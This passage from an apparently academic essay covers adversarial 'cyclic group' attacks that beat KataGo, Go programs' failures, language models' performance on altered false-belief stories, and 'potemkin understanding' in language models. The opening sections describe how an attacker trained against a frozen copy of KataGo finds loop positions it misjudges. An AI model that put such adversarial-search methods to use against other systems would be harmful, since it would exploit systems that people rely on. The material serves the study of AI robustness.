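The new loops look much like the old ones to a person and are just as easy to counter. Tseng and colleagues judged that an amateur could find the right defence almost every time. They call a system "human-robust" if an ordinary skilled person, asked to take over at particular moments, could not consistently and intentionally get a much better result. None of the programs they tested met this standard.

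### KataGo in 2026

Those win rates are for networks from 2024 or earlier. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, because its training included many more examples. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Loops vary in size, in their eyes and liberties, and in how they interact with other groups, and the network still misjudges some combinations.

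In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, played three games against KataGo. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he received a two-stone handicap because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. According to 羊城晚报's report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the two stones gave him a lead of about 17 points at the start. He lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points, after an opening that settled much of the board early and helped him protect his lead. He then won the third game and the match.

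Researchers still rely on KataGo to judge which groups are alive. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's estimates of who controls each point and checks them against Leela Zero. Even where the two programs differed most, they broadly agreed about which groups were alive. This agreement is useful evidence that the estimates are reliable in ordinary positions, but the check could miss errors about loops, which both programs tend to make.

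### What the attack refutes

KataGo's losses are compatible with the claim that it beats top humans in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from ratings, which assume that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. Their own attacker violates that assumption, but the ratings can still be accurate for players who don't use the trick. The 2026 match is more direct evidence of its strength, since the world's best player needed a large head start to have a roughly equal chance.

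*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* takes a stricter view, on the grounds that strong human players can beat the strongest programs. If "superhuman" means able to beat every person, including people who have studied the program's flaws, then the version of KataGo that Pelrine played was not superhuman. Most people use the word to mean that a Go program beats the best players under normal match conditions, which KataGo does.

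A single position that an ordinary player handles better refutes the claim that KataGo plays every position at a superhuman level, and the attackers produce such positions in game after game. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, KataGo would have the capability if it reliably succeeded with some particular amount of search. More search does correct some errors. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions it had previously misplayed. But it still lost most of its games against the attacker at ten million visits, so too little search doesn't fully explain the failure.

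It is harder to say whether KataGo has the concept of a safe group. Tseng and colleagues write that Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". But people make mistakes about loops too. Wu mentions the two-headed dragon, a living loop whose eyes look false, which can fool people when they first see it. A beginner who thinks this group is dead is mistaken, but nobody would say she doesn't know what a safe group is.

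The beginner can usually correct her mistake after a short explanation, as Burge's patient did. KataGo cannot use such an explanation, so it needs many examples and may still fail on the next variation. This is good evidence that its grasp of safety is less general than hers, even though she judges most other positions far worse than KataGo does.

KataGo's training rewarded it for winning games, and a looped group without liberties is captured like any other. Its judgements about looped groups are therefore errors by that standard, rather than correct applications of a different concept that fits its mistaken count of liberties.

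If having the concept requires judging safety correctly in all but the hardest positions, KataGo does not have it. One can still make the weaker claim that KataGo can identify which groups are safe in ordinary games and uses this to choose its moves. If Wu is right, its method works in those games because liberties help determine which groups live, and KataGo counts them correctly when there is no loop. KataGo is therefore unlike Kevin, who was supposed to detect forgeries but sorted vases by their condition.

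### Losing to a weaker player

KataGo's repeated losses to a much weaker opponent reveal a gap in its skill. The attacker plays worse than KataGo in general and wins because KataGo makes one particular kind of mistake. KataGo's defenders could say that it merely lost to an opponent who was better on the day, just as a chess novice can lose to a grandmaster without anyone concluding that the novice can't play chess. But the grandmaster wins because she plays better in general, and we would expect a player whose skill is even but limited to lose to her.

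The attacker had an unusual advantage because it could practice against an exact copy of its opponent. Wang and colleagues point out that people on Go servers have a milder version of it, since they can play a program repeatedly and adjust while the program stays the same.

Suppose someone had an exact copy of a human champion that forgot every game as soon as it ended. A weak player could try thousands of openings against the copy and keep whatever worked. If the copy always answered the same moves in the same way, he could use a strong program to find one winning game, then memorise that game. He might then beat the real champion without understanding why his moves were good, as long as the champion played the same way as the copy. That loss would not show that the champion was bad at Go, and losing to a weak but well-rehearsed opponent doesn't show that KataGo is bad at Go either.

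But the trick against KataGo works from many different positions and against programs the attacker had never played, whereas a game memorised to beat Shin would probably be useless against another champion. Rehearsal might also uncover a general weakness that all champions share, but nobody can test this because, as with the altered images, there is no copy of a person's brain to practise on.

The kind of mistake also matters. A champion under this sort of attack would probably lose through subtle errors that only another expert could explain, whereas KataGo overlooks a threat that amateurs can see. After losing a large looped group once, the champion would also watch for loops in the next game, including loops of a different size or in another part of the board. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the frozen KataGo could not learn between games. But KataGo's developers then trained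 it on loops for more than a year, and the May 2024 version still lost to a bigger loop.

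## Language models on false-belief stories

Early language models passed a false-belief test that psychologists designed for young children, but failed when researchers changed small details of the stories. Later models pass many of the changed versions too. KataGo, by contrast, kept losing to new kinds of loops after its developers had trained it on old ones.

False-belief stories are used to test theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know, want and believe. In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

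The right answer is the basket. A child who goes only by what she knows will say the box, because that is where the marble is. To answer correctly, she has to keep track of where Sally thinks the marble is and set aside her own knowledge when she predicts what Sally will do. Psychologists use a false belief because, if Sally had stayed and watched, a child could correctly answer "the box" without thinking about Sally at all. Children usually begin to pass at about four.

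A second version uses a misleading container. A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. To pass, the child has to say that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate.

### Kosinski's forty tasks

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave language models new stories of both kinds. In the first version of the study, davinci-003, an early form of GPT-3.5, solved 90 percent of them. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged by itself as models got better at language.

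A model could pass false-belief stories by assuming that the main character is always wrong. After criticism from reviewers and others, Kosinski revised the stories and added controls in which the character's belief is true. In one control Sam opens the bag before reading the label, in another the label is correct, and in a third a cousin phones to tell her what is inside. Each of the 40 tasks now had a false-belief story, three controls, and a copy of all four with details such as popcorn and chocolate swapped. For each story, the model had to complete one sentence about the facts and one about the character's belief, and it solved a task only if all 16 answers were right.

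The score of davinci-003 fell to 60 percent with the revised stories and to 20 percent with the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 percent. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compares the 75 percent with the performance of six-year-olds. The scoring was stricter than in most studies of children, so the comparison may be unfair to GPT-4.

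Kosinski argued that anyone who accepts the false-belief test for children should either credit language models that pass it with theory of mind or doubt the test. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that the controls should go further. They want researchers to try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting a language model with theory of mind, as researchers who study animals do.

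### Ullman's altered stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took two of Kosinski's original stories and made four changes to each. The stories were the one about Sam's bag and one in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. After each change, the character being asked about should no longer hold the false belief. The table shows the probability that davinci-003 gave to the wrong answer when completing a sentence about what that character thinks.

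| Change to the story | Probability of wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around the room | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
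| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The model did better on a less direct question about the transparent bag. When asked to complete "She loves eating" in a story where Sam was delighted to find the bag, it favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58 percent to 36. Ullman had at first reported that the model favoured chocolate, apparently because the prompt contained an extra space between two sentences.

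Ullman concluded that the model probably had nothing like theory of mind, and argued that "outlying failure cases should outweigh average success rates". He imagined a machine that someone says has learned to multiply. It answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be over 99 percent, but a better conclusion is that it memorised the easy products.

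### When one failure should count for more

The multiplication example is convincing because memorising easy products would explain both the successes and the failure, but some failures don't cast doubt on earlier successes. The correct product is 55,593. Someone who answered 55,493 would probably know how to multiply and have slipped while adding. An answer of 12 would cast doubt on the earlier successes, because the person would probably have no method for large numbers.

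Ullman's stories offer only two likely answers, so the wrong answer is always the one that was right before the change. The model's confidence is therefore better evidence of why it erred than the wrong answer itself. A reader confused by the new stories might waver between popcorn and chocolate, but davinci-003 was nearly certain of the old answer, as we would expect if it was following the usual plot.

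Kosinski objected that a model's failure on a few stories doesn't prove that it can't solve others, or show what share of stories it can solve. This is a good objection to estimating a success rate from eight stories. But Ullman was asking whether the successes came from a general ability, and for that question a well-chosen failure can matter more than the rate. Kosinski's scoring relies on the same idea, since a model that gets 15 of the 16 answers right gets no credit for the task. His control story about the cousin is also nearly the same as Ullman's story about the friend.

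Ullman's rule would have odd results if we applied it strictly to people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave altered stories like his to 757 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). These people did better than the language models but still failed on half of the alterations, and nobody would conclude that they can't understand false beliefs. A distracted adult might miss the word "transparent" and say that Sam expects chocolate. If she reread the story and corrected herself, we would attribute her mistake to inattention.

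Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that some young children who fail the usual tests show signs of theory of mind when psychologists make the task less demanding. Altered stories often make the task more demanding by adding physical facts or extra events to keep track of. Hu and colleagues would still accept the strictest adversarial standard for a product that could harm its users, but they want scientific tests to isolate the ability being tested.

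Ullman's original paper responds differently, arguing that we don't judge people by their answers alone. It would be rude to ignore a person who told us to have a nice day, but we can ignore a recorded voice that says the same thing. Children also learn from far less language than a model does, and we have reason to think that their minds work differently. So Ullman thinks we can trust the test for children and remain sceptical of a machine that passes it, even one that passes every altered story. This exempts children and distracted adults from his rule, but it also means that the models' failures are only part of his case. The rest depends on how the machine gets its answers.

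### Finding out what went wrong

Kosinski suggested that davinci-003 might simply not understand transparency. He compared it to poor children who failed an item on an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this kind of explanation on GPT-4 and a later version of GPT-3.5. In their stories Anna finds, for example, a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". GPT-4 got about 20 percent of these right. Adding that anyone could see inside made no difference, so the meaning of "transparent" was probably not the obstacle. Adding that Anna looked at the container raised the score to 40 percent, and adding that she also recognised what was inside raised it to 90 percent.

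The score was 27 percent when the last hint stated that Anna recognised what the label said, and 56 percent when it stated that she "visualized" the contents. GPT-3.5 reached only 54 percent with the most helpful hint.

Working out that someone who looks into a clear container will know what it holds is part of theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge. The hint gave GPT-4 most of what it had failed to infer about Anna, so it did more than remove an obstacle to showing theory of mind. The result is better evidence that GPT-4 could use a fact about what Anna knew than that it could work out that fact. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns but are less robust than people.

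In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied attention heads in two smaller models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers ran a model on two versions of a story, copied the output of one head from the first run into the second, and measured how much this shifted the answer.

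Two largely separate groups of attention heads mattered. The first registers whether a character's information is out of date, and the second retrieves the old or the new location. In Qwen, much the same heads also registered outdated information in stories without any beliefs, such as one about a photograph of a food truck that later drives away, and in code where one variable keeps a copy of a list after the original has changed. When Sahin and colleagues added the "out of date" signal from the photograph stories to the belief stories, the answers shifted slightly more than when they used the signal from the belief stories themselves. The signal from code had about three-quarters of the effect.

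People may process false beliefs differently, since one region of the human brain responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Rejecting the model's method for that reason alone would be human-centred bias. The method also makes failure on an altered story weaker evidence against these models' competence. A model that had only memorised the Sally and Anne story would not need the same attention heads to read code, so these models' successes on simple stories probably have a more general source.

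This may not explain davinci-003's errors, because that model may have worked differently. Sahin and colleagues also used simple stories with a single change, and have not tested whether the same heads matter in more complicated ones. They cite a 2025 study by Sclar and colleagues, in which a program varied who entered, left, spoke and moved things, and searched for stories that models got wrong. GPT-4o scored 9 percent on the stories the program found, and Llama-3.1-70B scored zero. These scores aren't typical, because the search selected for failures, but they show that models also failed on stories without transparent bags.

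### Models that reason before they answer

Since late 2024, companies have released reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four of them: Claude, GPT-5, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Claude was the only one whose reasoning they could switch off, so they tested it with and without reasoning.

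Ullman's stories had been public for almost three years and could have been in the models' training data, so De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that holds toys but is labeled "nike shoes". In another, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. Answers earned full marks if they and the reasoning were right, and half marks if they were close or if the model changed its mind when asked to explain. The table gives average scores in percent.

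| Model | Misleading labels and signs | Transparent bag and aquarium | Flower on a chest, then on a suitcase | Adu hears about the move | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 71 |
| Claude, no reasoning | 69 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 81 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Grok-3-mini | 88 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 64 |

Claude scored 100 percent on the standard Sally-Anne stories with or without reasoning. Reasoning made a difference mainly when a story contained something misleading. De Haan and colleagues infer that reasoning makes a model more robust, meaning better at finding a solution it could already reach, but does not give it a new way of thinking about minds. They rely partly on earlier research, mostly on other kinds of problems, which found that reasoning training helps a model find correct answers more often without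 extending the range of problems it can solve.

They suggest that the two flower stories are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation for failures on Ullman's stories: a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. But Claude, GPT-5 and R1 all got full marks on the see-through shoe box, so transparency alone can't be the problem.

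The stories themselves may partly explain the zeros. In Ullman's version with the cat on the box, John looks around the room, but the matching flower story leaves this out, so Adu might walk straight to the chest where he left the flower. Both flower stories also end by stating that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. Hu and colleagues warn that readers expect each sentence of a written story to be there for a reason, and this sentence suggests that Adu is mistaken. The zeros are therefore weak evidence of a missing ability.

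Still, in its reasoning about the flower and the suitcase, Claude mistook the story for a classic false-belief task and gave the classic answer. Other results suggest that reasoning models may expect false beliefs too readily. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a set of reworded Sally-Anne stories. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 100 percent of the false-belief questions right but only 36 percent of the true-belief ones. A model that assumed everyone was mistaken would get all of the false-belief questions right and none of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason first, got 38.5 percent of the false-belief questions and 80.5 percent of the true-belief ones right.

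The reasoning model's average was higher, at 68 percent against 59.5. But its gain on false-belief stories came with a large loss on their controls, so the gain doesn't simply reflect greater robustness. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Going from low to high effort lowered o3-mini's true-belief score from 65.5 to 28.5 percent but raised o1's from 37 to 49 percent.

### What a later success says about the earlier model

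De Haan and colleagues think that earlier models largely had the skills they needed, and that odd prompts disturbed their reasoning. They also say that, for their purposes, acting as if one had a skill is equivalent to having it. Together, these claims imply that a model that failed a story would have acted correctly under some other conditions. Researchers can test that by changing the conditions while keeping the model the same.

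In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes a label for it and then reads "nike shoes". With reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, Claude withdrew the answer and explained that Jake had put the toys there himself. The question may have hinted that the answer was wrong, but Claude also got the story right without being questioned when reasoning was switched on. Like BERT's grasp of relative clauses, the ability seems to have been unused rather than missing.

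The case for davinci-003 is much weaker. If it had the ability but used it unreliably, it should have given the right answer fairly often. Yet on the direct question about the transparent bag, it gave popcorn a probability of zero. The best evidence for the ability is the 58 percent it gave popcorn on what Sam loves eating, but an extra space reversed that result. It could complete the usual stories, but there is little evidence that it could detect when the usual answer no longer applied.

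GPT-5's success on similar stories doesn't change this, because GPT-5 is a different model with different training. A developer can also remove failures one by one, which Hu and colleagues compare to adding each missed product to a multiplication table.

To learn more about an old model, researchers would have to test it again with hints, worked examples or more room to reason, which is not always possible. When Pi and colleagues wanted to run their follow-up stories, OpenAI had already retired the version of GPT-3.5 they had used.

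## Language models that define a concept but misapply it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could both explain an idea and use it, whereas the false-belief stories tested only whether they could use it. They asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem missing the last word of the third line. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the poem needed a word like "stout". GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no.

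"Soft" has the same vowel as "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have matched the wrong lines. But it had just explained which lines should rhyme, and it could tell that these two didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human would give this combination of answers. They call it "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Goodfellow and colleagues had compared image classifiers to.

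### Keystone sets

A few questions are usually enough to test whether a student understands a concept because, as Mancoridis and colleagues point out, people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways and tend to do so consistently. Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define the word wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

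Let X be the set of all texts that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each text x in X the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*. Fₕ is the set of interpretations people can have, including mistaken ones.

A keystone set S is a set of texts from X chosen so that any human interpretation in Fₕ that matches the correct interpretation, f*, on every text in S also matches it on the rest of X. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing any text would break this guarantee. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches f* on every text in S but differs from f* elsewhere in X.

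Suppose people misunderstand ABAB in only two ways. Some think that neighbouring lines rhyme, and others think that only the second and fourth lines have to. The table shows how each group and an imaginary language model would answer three questions.

| Interpretation | Q1: Does ABAB mean that line 1 rhymes with 3, and 2 with 4? | Q2: Is a poem ending "out, frost, stout, lost" ABAB? | Q3: Is a poem ending "out, frost, soft, lost" ABAB? |
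|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neighbouring lines rhyme | No | No | No |
| Only lines 2 and 4 must rhyme | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Question 1 is a keystone set by itself, because only people who understand ABAB answer yes. Questions 2 and 3 together form another keystone set, though neither is enough alone. The model passes question 1 but gets question 3 wrong, which no person in this example would do. An examiner who asked only question 1 would therefore wrongly credit the model with understanding ABAB, even though a pass is sufficient evidence for the people in this example.

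Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone questions are valid for language models if the models can interpret concepts only in the ways people do. School and professional exams, which many benchmarks reuse, would therefore be poor tests of a model that can misunderstand concepts in ways people don't.

The definition doesn't fully fit the rhyme example, because it assumes that a model has a single interpretation that sorts texts into valid and invalid. GPT-4o gave a correct definition and correctly judged that the two words don't rhyme. It failed only when it had to produce a word, and it might have correctly rejected the finished poem.

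### How often models misapply what they can define

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They themselves graded the models' definitions and found 94.2 percent correct. Definitions are common in the text that models learn from, so memory may account for much of that score.

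The models then had to use the concepts. In classification, they decided whether an example fitted the concept. In generation, they wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as involving friendship and containing the word "gravity". In editing, they changed an example to make it fit the concept or stop fitting it. The potemkin rate is based on the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing.

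These rates aren't directly comparable. A model that guessed would get half of the yes-or-no classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to make guessing score 1. Dividing 0.55 by two gives an error rate of 27.5 percent. They did not double the rates for generation and editing, so models actually made fewer errors in classification than in the other tasks. (The version of the paper in the conference proceedings gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but its figures for the seven models still average 0.55.)

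Doubling the error rate makes the result look worse, but the plain rate can understate how much a model doesn't know, because some guesses are correct. A model that knew the answers to 45 percent of the questions and guessed the rest, with a 50 percent chance of being right each time, would also get 27.5 percent wrong.

Failure rates also varied with the kind of concept. Gemini 2.0 failed to generate a valid example for any of the game theory concepts it had defined correctly. Some of these prompts set hard conditions, such as requiring every number in a table of winnings to be different, so a model could understand the concept and still fail. But Claude 3.5 failed only 22 percent of the time, so it was possible to meet the conditions.

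For psychological biases, Claude 3.5 generated a suitable example every time but got 31 percent of the classification questions wrong. Those questions asked whether posters on the Reddit forum "Am I Overreacting" showed a particular bias, and the researchers took the majority view of three psychologists as the right answer. Disagreeing with psychologists about a stranger's post is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than claiming that "out" rhymes with "soft".

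### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept might have a mistaken but consistent idea of it, like a person who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables. To test for this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own output in a separate conversation and asked whether that output was an example of the concept.

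The published incoherence score of 0.22 is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves about 11 percent of the time. GPT-4o did so 32 percent of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, less than 2 percent. A failure to carry out the task could cause these contradictions, but a single consistent misunderstanding could not. For instance, GPT-4o might define a slant rhyme correctly, write a pair of words that isn't one, and then correctly judge that the pair isn't a slant rhyme when given it again.

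Another procedure uses no human graders. It starts with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic and professional subjects. When a model answers one correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and separately tries to make a subtly wrong version of each answer. The model then grades the answers. The published rate is 0.62, which means 31 percent of the grades differed from the expected ones.

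Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding because it misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake. But it is a lower bound only if every unexpected grade reflects a misunderstanding of the concept. In their own example, Claude correctly answers that two people are third cousins if a grandfather of one's father and a grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, then marks that answer wrong. Claude may be confused about what a third cousin is, or may have miscounted the generations. A model could also fail to insert an error when told to, and then correctly mark the unchanged answer as right. The procedure would count that as potemkin understanding too.

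### People who can't apply their definitions

Many students memorise definitions they can't use. Suppose we add to the table a student who has memorised the definition of ABAB but is bad at hearing rhymes. She answers question 1 correctly and may get question 3 wrong, so question 1 is no longer a keystone set.

*MalruleLib* (2026), a collection of wrong rules students follow in mathematics, supports both sides of this dispute. The collection is evidence that people's mistakes are often systematic, as the framework requires. But the paper also cites research showing that students often fail to apply their knowledge in new contexts. For example, a student may add fractions correctly on paper but fail when the same problem is about slices of pizza.

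Mancoridis and colleagues accept that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen her use it. They therefore tried larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They report that models that passed answered ten more classification questions correctly 19 percent of the time when the set required only a definition, and 40 percent of the time when it also required four classifications.

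The gain they call modest was measured against a demanding standard, ten right answers in a row. If every question were equally hard and errors were independent, a model that answered 85 percent of questions correctly would meet that standard only about 20 percent of the time. To meet it 40 percent of the time, the model would have to answer about 91 percent correctly.

No group of people took the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues address the worry that the tasks might also be too hard for people with selected examples of errors that people who understood the concept would not make. In one, GPT-4o correctly explains what an uncle is but gives the wrong answer when asked whether a family of brothers, a sister, a wife and a mother includes an uncle and his nephew. Few adults would get that wrong if they took their time. It is less clear that people who can define a Nash equilibrium could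 construct one on request. The potemkin rates therefore show that models often misapply concepts they can define, but not how much more often than people.

### Newer models

The original seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the test for five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one grid into the other, then applies it to a new grid.

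For each puzzle, the models had to define the rule by writing a program that applied it. They also had to judge whether five pairs of grids followed the rule, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one. They solved 63 to 89 percent of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 percent. They passed all five on 1 to 8 percent of 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand.

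Part of the drop comes from requiring five passes instead of one. A model that passed each test 85 percent of the time would pass all five only 44 percent of the time if its failures were independent. Beger and colleagues therefore compared giving GPT-5.4 five different tests once each with giving it the same test five times, using 20 puzzles on which it had already passed every test. The five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5 percent of trials, and the repeated test did so in 20.2 percent. So testing several uses of a rule reveals more failures, but many of them would also have appeared if the model had repeated one test.

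Beger and colleagues also looked at cases where a model wrote a program that worked on the puzzle's own grids, but the model itself gave a wrong answer on another test. That answer matched the program's output only 21.1 percent of the time, so mistakes in the program could explain few of these failures. They call this pattern potemkin-like. But the models took each test in a new conversation, so they had to work out the rule again and may have settled on a different one. GPT-4o's mistake with "soft", by contrast, involved a rhyme scheme it already knew.

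Recent studies have also found that models apply rules unevenly. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested models on puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one grid in 93.21 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17 percent.

Giving a model the rule doesn't always help. In an experiment in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B had to say whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told it to assume that they were, read from left to right, and change its answer if it found one that wasn't. These instructions improved its accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. We wouldn't conclude that a person who lost her place in a very long list didn't know what "all" means.

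The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model recognised what characters knew or believed 99.4 percent of the time on one benchmark, but was right only 27.5 percent of the time when it had to use this to predict or judge what they did. On another benchmark, the models' gaps were below 9 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at applying its understanding than at showing it directly.

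A good definition may not be reliable evidence that a model understands definitions. According to *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models can tell when someone uses a technical term in the wrong context, but they sometimes accept incomplete definitions and reject correct ones. If a model can write a definition but fail to recognise one, an examiner would learn little by only asking it to write definitions.

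### Abilities and internal models

Whether GPT-4o understands ABAB depends partly on what understanding is. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, compares two main kinds of account. Ability-based accounts define understanding by what a system can do, while model-based accounts define it by what the system has inside, such as an accurate representation of how things are related.

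The review illustrates the difference with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of past measurements, and EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance. On a test that uses times from the table, LOOK-UP gets 83 percent right and EQUATION gets 76 percent.

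Someone who thinks understanding consists of benchmark performance might say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION. A person examining their internals would probably prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. The two could agree about every score and still disagree about whether the scores constitute understanding or are only evidence of it.

We can still favour EQUATION on an ability-based account if we include performance on new cases. LOOK-UP has no answer for a time that isn't in its table, while EQUATION can calculate one. But then we have to choose which new cases count. A feather in air falls much more slowly than the formula predicts, so we have to decide whether to credit EQUATION with understanding falling objects in general or only those in a vacuum.

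Model-based accounts of understanding have trouble with information that a system contains but doesn't use properly. Chen and colleagues imagine researchers finding that a person's brain encodes information matching Newton's law of gravitation, although the person often misapplies the law. We might hesitate to say that this person understands it. A defender of the model-based view could require that the representation also guide behaviour, but understanding would then depend partly on abilities again.

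Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, defend a model-based view that includes such a requirement. They discuss a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appears when the model processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages or a picture of it. When researchers forced this activity to ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. The pattern therefore affects the model's output as well as responding to references to the bridge.

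Beckmann and Queloz count such patterns as the lowest of three levels of understanding. The second level is connections between concepts, where the connections represent facts, and the third is compact mechanisms that capture a general principle. Beckmann and Queloz add that a model can have these mechanisms and still rely on cruder rules of thumb for some tasks.

### What each account makes of the rhyme

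On an ability-based account, whether GPT-4o understands the ABAB rhyme scheme depends on which abilities that understanding requires. GPT-4o could explain the scheme and tell that two words don't rhyme, but it failed to complete a poem. If understanding requires all three abilities, this failure counts against GPT-4o. But it is weak evidence that GPT-4o couldn't do the task, since even a good golfer sometimes misses a putt. A tester could find out by giving GPT-4o many more poems with different words missing.

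On a model-based account, we learn less from the wrong word. We would want to know whether GPT-4o has an internal representation of which words sound alike, and whether it used that representation when it chose "soft". Its correct answer about "out" and "soft" suggests it had some information about how they sound. Perhaps it chose a word that suited a resting cat and sounded like the line above, without comparing that word with "out". If so, GPT-4o would resemble the person who misapplies Newton's law, except that it did use the information when asked directly.

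Evaluators could test this explanation by having GPT-4o list words that rhyme with "out" before it fills the gap. If it then completed such poems correctly, it probably had the information all along and failed to use it. If it still chose words like "soft", the information would be of little use for writing verse, and there would be good reason, on an ability-based account, to deny that it could follow an ABAB scheme.

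Chen and colleagues also discuss requirements that people could add to either account. One is having the right history, such as having learned about strawberries through some connection to real strawberries. Another is having the right kind of experience. Someone who thinks that understanding rhyme requires hearing the sounds might deny that GPT-4o understood rhyme even if the model had chosen "stout".

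### Degrees of understanding

Both accounts allow understanding to come in degrees, but they measure it differently. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding means better performance or success in a wider range of situations. On a model-based account, it can mean representing more basic principles. Newton's laws are deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary motion in this sense, because Kepler's can be derived from Newton's.

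These measures could rank two poets differently. Suppose one writes perfect ABAB verses by ear but has never thought about why they sound right, while the other knows how rhyme and stress work but writes clumsy verses. The first is better at writing poetry, but the second may have a deeper internal model of it. If the second can also spot and explain errors, an ability-based account could favour either poet, depending on how it weights the tasks.

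Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models' understanding in use as real but uneven. This describes GPT-4o better than a plain yes or no, since its definition and its judgement about "out" and "soft" were right. But "partly understands ABAB" could also describe a student who writes good verses but can't define the term, and that student would need different help.

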